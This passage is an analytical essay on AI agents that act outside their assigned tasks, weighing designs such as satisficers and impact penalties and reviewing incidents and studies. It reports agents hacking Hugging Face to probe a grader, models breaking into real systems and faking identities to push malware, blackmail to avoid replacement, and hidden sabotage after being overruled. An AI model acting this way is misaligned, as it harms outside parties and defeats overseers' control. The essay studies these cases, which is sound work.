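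Limiting a goal to one place doesn't help much on its own. Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to defend and improve it. A time limit can help more, because an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday gains nothing from a mine that opens on Saturday. But the deadline doesn't restrain what the agent does before Friday, and the damage could last long after that.

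One could also build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer whose goal is at least a 95% chance of 100 sound paperclips can make 105 and stop. But Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that building a maximiser would also be a good enough plan, because a machine that turns whole planets into paperclips would almost certainly produce 100 of them. He adds that for a lazy agent, making a servant that isn't lazy might take the least effort.

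This shows that the rule permits a disaster, but the agent wouldn't necessarily choose one. If a satisficer considers easy plans first, it will think of making 105 paperclips long before designing another mind. The danger is greater when the task is hard. If no simple plan has a 95% chance of curing a disease, the easiest plan that reaches 95% might be to build a more powerful machine.

### Low impact and cheap preferences

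Designers could also penalise an agent for changing the world. Its utility would be the value of its task minus a penalty for the difference between the resulting world and the one that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. Such an agent would prefer the Earth more or less as it was, so it would not be indifferent to the planet. In Theorem 3, the penalty contributes to Δ, the most that the state of a region can matter to the agent. If taking the Earth would gain the agent only a billionth of what it could otherwise have, a very small penalty would stop it.

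It is hard to decide which changes to penalise. Every action moves air and warms its surroundings, so a penalty on all changes would make the agent do nothing. Penalising only the changes on a chosen list would require knowing everything that should be on it, and nobody does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness in their remedy of holding the omitted attributes fixed. Measuring changes against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing can also give it a reason to cancel the effects of its own work. If a new bridge brings visitors to a quiet village, a builder who has to minimise changes could reduce his penalty by blocking the road to keep them away.

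Low impact also conflicts with some of the things people want powerful AI to do. Ending a common disease, for example, would change the world enormously. The agent's designers would have to exempt good effects from the penalty, which would require specifying which effects are good.

Under a 2026 proposal, developers would leave an AI system's unintended preferences in place and satisfy those that require few resources. Suppose a system wants a high score in some record, which its developers can easily provide, and they give it 99% of what it could ever want as long as it behaves. A successful takeover would get it 100% and a failed one would get it nothing, so it would try only if it thought its chance of success was above 99%. If the developers gave it only 20%, it would try at any chance above 20%.

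The proposal works for preferences that are easy to satisfy, but not for open-ended ones. If an agent values galaxies in proportion to their number, and people can offer it only a billionth of what it could conquer, it would gain on average by attacking whenever its chance of success was above one in a billion. Even a system with 99% of what it wants would have a reason to attack if it were certain to win. The proposal therefore helps most while an attack could still fail.

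### What training and profit select for

These designs help only if people use them. Yudkowsky thinks companies won't be satisfied with undemanding machines. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue. He adds that some people stop working after they earn a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

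He thinks training creates persistence in a similar way. Developers reward a system for solving difficult problems, so it learns to notice its errors and try another approach. The chess program Stockfish has no passion for pawns, but it fights for every one because it searches for moves that lead to a win. Developers could build a version that gives away a pawn when a win is certain, but it would be more complicated. In his view, a system relaxed enough to be safe would not be able to cure cancer, and a company would keep training until it had one that could. His main example is a security test in which an OpenAI model worked around a fault instead of giving up.

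Yudkowsky also gives a more technical reason to expect open-ended goals. Training might produce a utility function with a hundred uncontrolled parts, and the agent could always use more energy if even one part had no limit. If each part independently had a 5% chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one was would be about 99.4%. If each part's chance were one in ten thousand, it would be about 1%. Yudkowsky thinks unlimited parts are likely because a utility function that covers the agent's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. Nobody has measured how likely such parts are in a trained system, and the conclusion depends heavily on the probability assumed.

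Gallow sets this question aside in the formal work, but finds it reasonable to think that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. Gallow also asks why a machine that plays chess or directs air traffic must want anything at all. Thorstad objects to predictions that leave out the judgement of designers, who can see which systems are dangerous and change them. Yudkowsky would reply that competition limits how much designers can use that judgement, since a rival can build the system that a careful company rejects.

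An agent can also be persistent without having an open-ended goal. Stockfish keeps searching for strong moves throughout a game, but it never tries to get a faster computer, because it searches only through chess moves. Customers want an AI that works hard on what they ask for and then stops. A coding agent that used $10,000 worth of computing to become slightly more certain that a $50 job was correct would lose money for its seller. The market therefore favours agents that persist without wasting resources, and an agent that learned to put a value on resources would stop much as the paperclip maker stops at 109.

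But an agent's owner pays only for the resources that somebody bills them for, so a company has less reason to train away an agent's willingness to use other people's property, especially if nobody notices. And the most valuable tasks resemble running a business or a research laboratory more than playing chess, and getting more money, equipment and influence is part of doing that work well. An agent trained on such tasks would get a lot of practice at acquiring resources, although it might still stop when its employer told it to.

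Yudkowsky's best point is that a few cautious developers aren't enough. If twelve companies each have an independent 10% chance of building an open-ended agent, the chance that at least one does is about 72%. He concludes that only an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would prevent this. But the calculation doesn't show that an open-ended agent would get its way. If the other eleven companies had built similarly powerful agents that guarded their own and their owners' resources, the twelfth company's agent might want all the Sun's energy but have no safe way to take it. It would be much more dangerous if it were far ahead of the others, which is also when Tarsney expects most agents to find power worth seeking.

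## What present AI agents do outside their assigned task

Nobody has built an agent like the one in Theorem 2, which is wholly indifferent to a region and always finds its best plan. But companies now give AI agents narrow tasks and leave them running for days, and the success of such a task doesn't depend on what happens to most of the world. An agent that takes something from the rest of the world because it would help with the task does on a small scale what the theorem describes.

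An agent can also act outside its task through side effects or mistakes about scope. For example, a builder may flood a meadow in the course of his work, or dig for stone on his neighbour's land because somebody gave him the wrong map. The digging can look just like deliberate trespass, because he wants the stone in both cases. The best test is whether he stops when he learns whose land it is.

Investigators judge what an AI agent wanted or believed mainly from its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. That text is useful evidence, but it may not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour.

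### A toy world and a broken exercise

SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019, is a set of grid puzzles that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of live cells persist, spread or die out. The agent scores points for building or removing certain patterns, and the score ignores the rest of the grid. Agents that learned from this score alone often destroyed patterns they had nothing to gain by touching. Alexander Turner and colleagues later penalised the agent for changing how well it could pursue a randomly generated second goal. This greatly reduced the damage and lowered the score only a little, so most of the damage had not helped the agents score.

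In September 2024, OpenAI reported on a security test in which its model o1-preview had to break into a program and read a secret string, called a flag. Yudkowsky uses this test as his main example of persistence. A fault in the setup kept the program from starting, so the model explored the test network, gained access to the system that ran the exercise, and used it to read the flag. The model had no other use for that system. OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of instrumental convergence, because the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. This was a single case inside OpenAI's own network, and nobody outside lost anything.

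### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

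OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must capture a flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. This is impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got in the wrong way.

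They therefore wanted to know how the grading worked, and hoped to find clues in other agents' records at Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents reached production credentials, private database records and private code.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the apparent motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. One attacker could have several motives:

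| Apparent motive | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, had taken part in the attack, and they worried that it might judge the agents too charitably. Even so, the main motive closely fits the definition of an instrumental act. No ExploitGym task gave an agent any reason to care about the state of Hugging Face's servers, and nearly all the attackers sought something from the servers that they expected to use elsewhere. The 66 that sought infrastructure or credentials are the nearest thing in the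 case to an agent that gathers resources before it has a specific use for them.

The agents' interest in Hugging Face also rose and fell with how useful the company seemed. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part before one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers. More than 90% of those active during the attack then joined. One of the most influential agents hoped that Hugging Face's machines also ran the ExploitGym programs, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. An agent that wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest. The later collapse in activity is weaker evidence of this pattern, because most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment, probably when an outside process shut them down.

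A misunderstanding of the task's scope doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and others made similar remarks. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

However, the agents were badly wrong about how they would be scored. According to the investigators, OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. They attacked a company for a benefit that didn't exist, unlike in Theorem 2, where the gain elsewhere is real. Neyer thinks imperfect knowledge might make a machine gentle for its own safety. Here it had the opposite effect, perhaps because the agents saw little danger to themselves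 in attacking somebody else's servers.

Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others, so the agents weren't simply maximising their own scores. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That could explain why they took orders from one another so readily, but the question was outside the scope of the inquiry.

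### When the agent has the wrong map

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests.

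Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
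- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

Both models began by believing that their target was part of the exercise. The internal model stopped when it learned otherwise. Opus 4.7 continued after learning that the company was real, though in two of the four runs it decided that the company must still be part of the exercise. Its conduct was therefore partly a mistake and partly instrumental, and we can't tell from the transcripts how much of it was each.

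Most of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package were bystanders, so what happened to them was a side effect. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new software. Mythos 5 hadn't known the company existed, but when the package sent back the company's credentials, the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

The same run contains a small example of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to open the account. It thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it looked for money to pay for the number. It tried several ways of getting money and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require a number. The task didn't mention money, and the model stopped looking for it once it had another way to get an email address.

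Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The first point is probably right, but the argument about indifferent agents doesn't depend on a machine having its own goal. In Minsky's example, a theorem-prover consumes the Earth in pursuit of a goal somebody gave it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a case of its own in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions:

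| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. On the day AISI published its report, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found further cases.

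The project had nothing to do with the challenge, but the agent appeared to believe it did, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. So the agent probably chose its target because it misunderstood the scope, but it used deception as a means to an end. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and waited a few minutes before having its second account post a supporting review, so that the review would look independent. The agent was paying careful attention to how people would react, but we can't tell from this whether it thought they were real. It would have had the same reason to fool simulated people if the exercise depended on them.

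AISI says that the agent did all this to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits an agent that does what someone asked by means that person would have forbidden.

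### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

Experiments let researchers vary an agent's circumstances, which they can't do with incidents. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

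The blackmail looks instrumental, since the model used the affair only to prevent its replacement. In some versions of the scenario, the model had a goal that the company was about to abandon, so replacing the model would have harmed that goal. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a conflict over goals nor a threat of replacement. But many still did when they were told that their replacement would share their goals. An agent that cared only about those goals would have had little reason to object to such a successor.

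Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, offer a different explanation of why Anthropic's models did this. They think the Claude 4 models had learned good behaviour mostly from conversations, with almost no examples of an AI using tools on its own, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing and continued the scenario as though it were a dramatic story about an AI.

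One of their results is hard to explain as pure calculation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't make sabotage more useful, but it could easily change what kind of character the model takes itself to be playing.

Retraining also lowered the rates. Across three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%, while training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

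According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on these tests. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence of a general change, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the same training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

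Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tried new scenarios on newer models, with 20 runs for each. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a fictional research project that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected on the grounds of the model's welfare, but the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in their 200 combined runs. Each of those ten openly blocked or altered the work in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

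These acts differ from the attack on Hugging Face because the agent interfered out of a preference about the thing it changed, so it was not indifferent. The scenario supplied that preference by giving the agent a history of objections. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected whether it hid the interference. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn that the rates therefore shouldn't be used to rank models.

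### Habit or calculation

How common such acts appear depends on which runs one counts. In AISI's tests, 112 of the 122 runs had none, as did almost all of Anthropic's 141,006 runs. On the message board, over 90% of the agents active during the attack joined in. Most of Anthropic's runs probably never gave the model a way to reach anyone's real systems, while every agent on the board could see hundreds of others at work on Hugging Face. The low figures therefore mostly reflect how often agents had an opportunity, whereas the board's figure shows how they acted when they had a very tempting one.

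All three incidents also came from security tests, in which developers or testers switch off a model's usual filters and ask it to break into systems. Many of the tasks were impossible as set. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how an agent would behave when booking flights, but better evidence of how it would behave on a hard task when the allowed methods fail. An agent has the strongest instrumental reason to go outside its task in that situation.

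None of these models is indifferent to people, because their developers train them not to harm anyone. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent chose not to delete or restart the company's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked on the message board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the second agent complied. In Theorem 3's terms, these agents put some value on what happened to other people, enough to rule out the email but not the break-in. An agent without that training might well have sent the email.

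It is harder to tell whether the agents were calculating at all. Yudkowsky points out that developers reward models for trying another way when one fails, and a model with that habit might try every option it finds without working out what each would achieve. Much of the attack on Hugging Face looks like this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and that many joined the work with little deliberation.

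Other agents did weigh the odds. One had prepared an experiment on the scoring system that would run when it submitted its answer. It estimated that the experiment could help only if its existing flag failed, which had a less than 5% chance of happening, and that the chance of spoiling its own task might be over 20%. It removed the experiment a few minutes before submitting, which an agent that blindly tried everything would not have done.

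Experiments could separate these readings by varying how useful an outside system is while keeping the agent's opportunity to reach it the same. If agents on ExploitGym had known that the scorer ignored their records, a calculating agent would have submitted its flag and left Hugging Face alone, while an agent acting from habit might have explored anyway. Researchers could test for a mistake about scope by stating in the instructions that certain systems are real and out of bounds. This would probably affect the models in Anthropic's incidents more than the Hugging Face attackers, which already seemed to know it.

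In most of the incidents so far, the agents thought the permitted method couldn't work at all. A further experiment could measure how much delay agents will accept to avoid harming people. Testers could offer a permitted method that takes 1% longer than breaking into somebody's server, then 10% longer, then twice as long, and record when each model switches to the break-in. An indifferent agent that saw no danger in breaking in would do it even to avoid the 1% delay. This matters because Christiano expects that sparing humans would slow a superintelligence down by only a tiny fraction.

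Training records would also help distinguish habit from calculation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Habit would be the better explanation if rule-breaking rose steadily while training rewarded it on similar tasks, and calculation would be if it appeared in unfamiliar settings only when it would benefit the agent. Outsiders have little chance of finding out which explanation fits the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.
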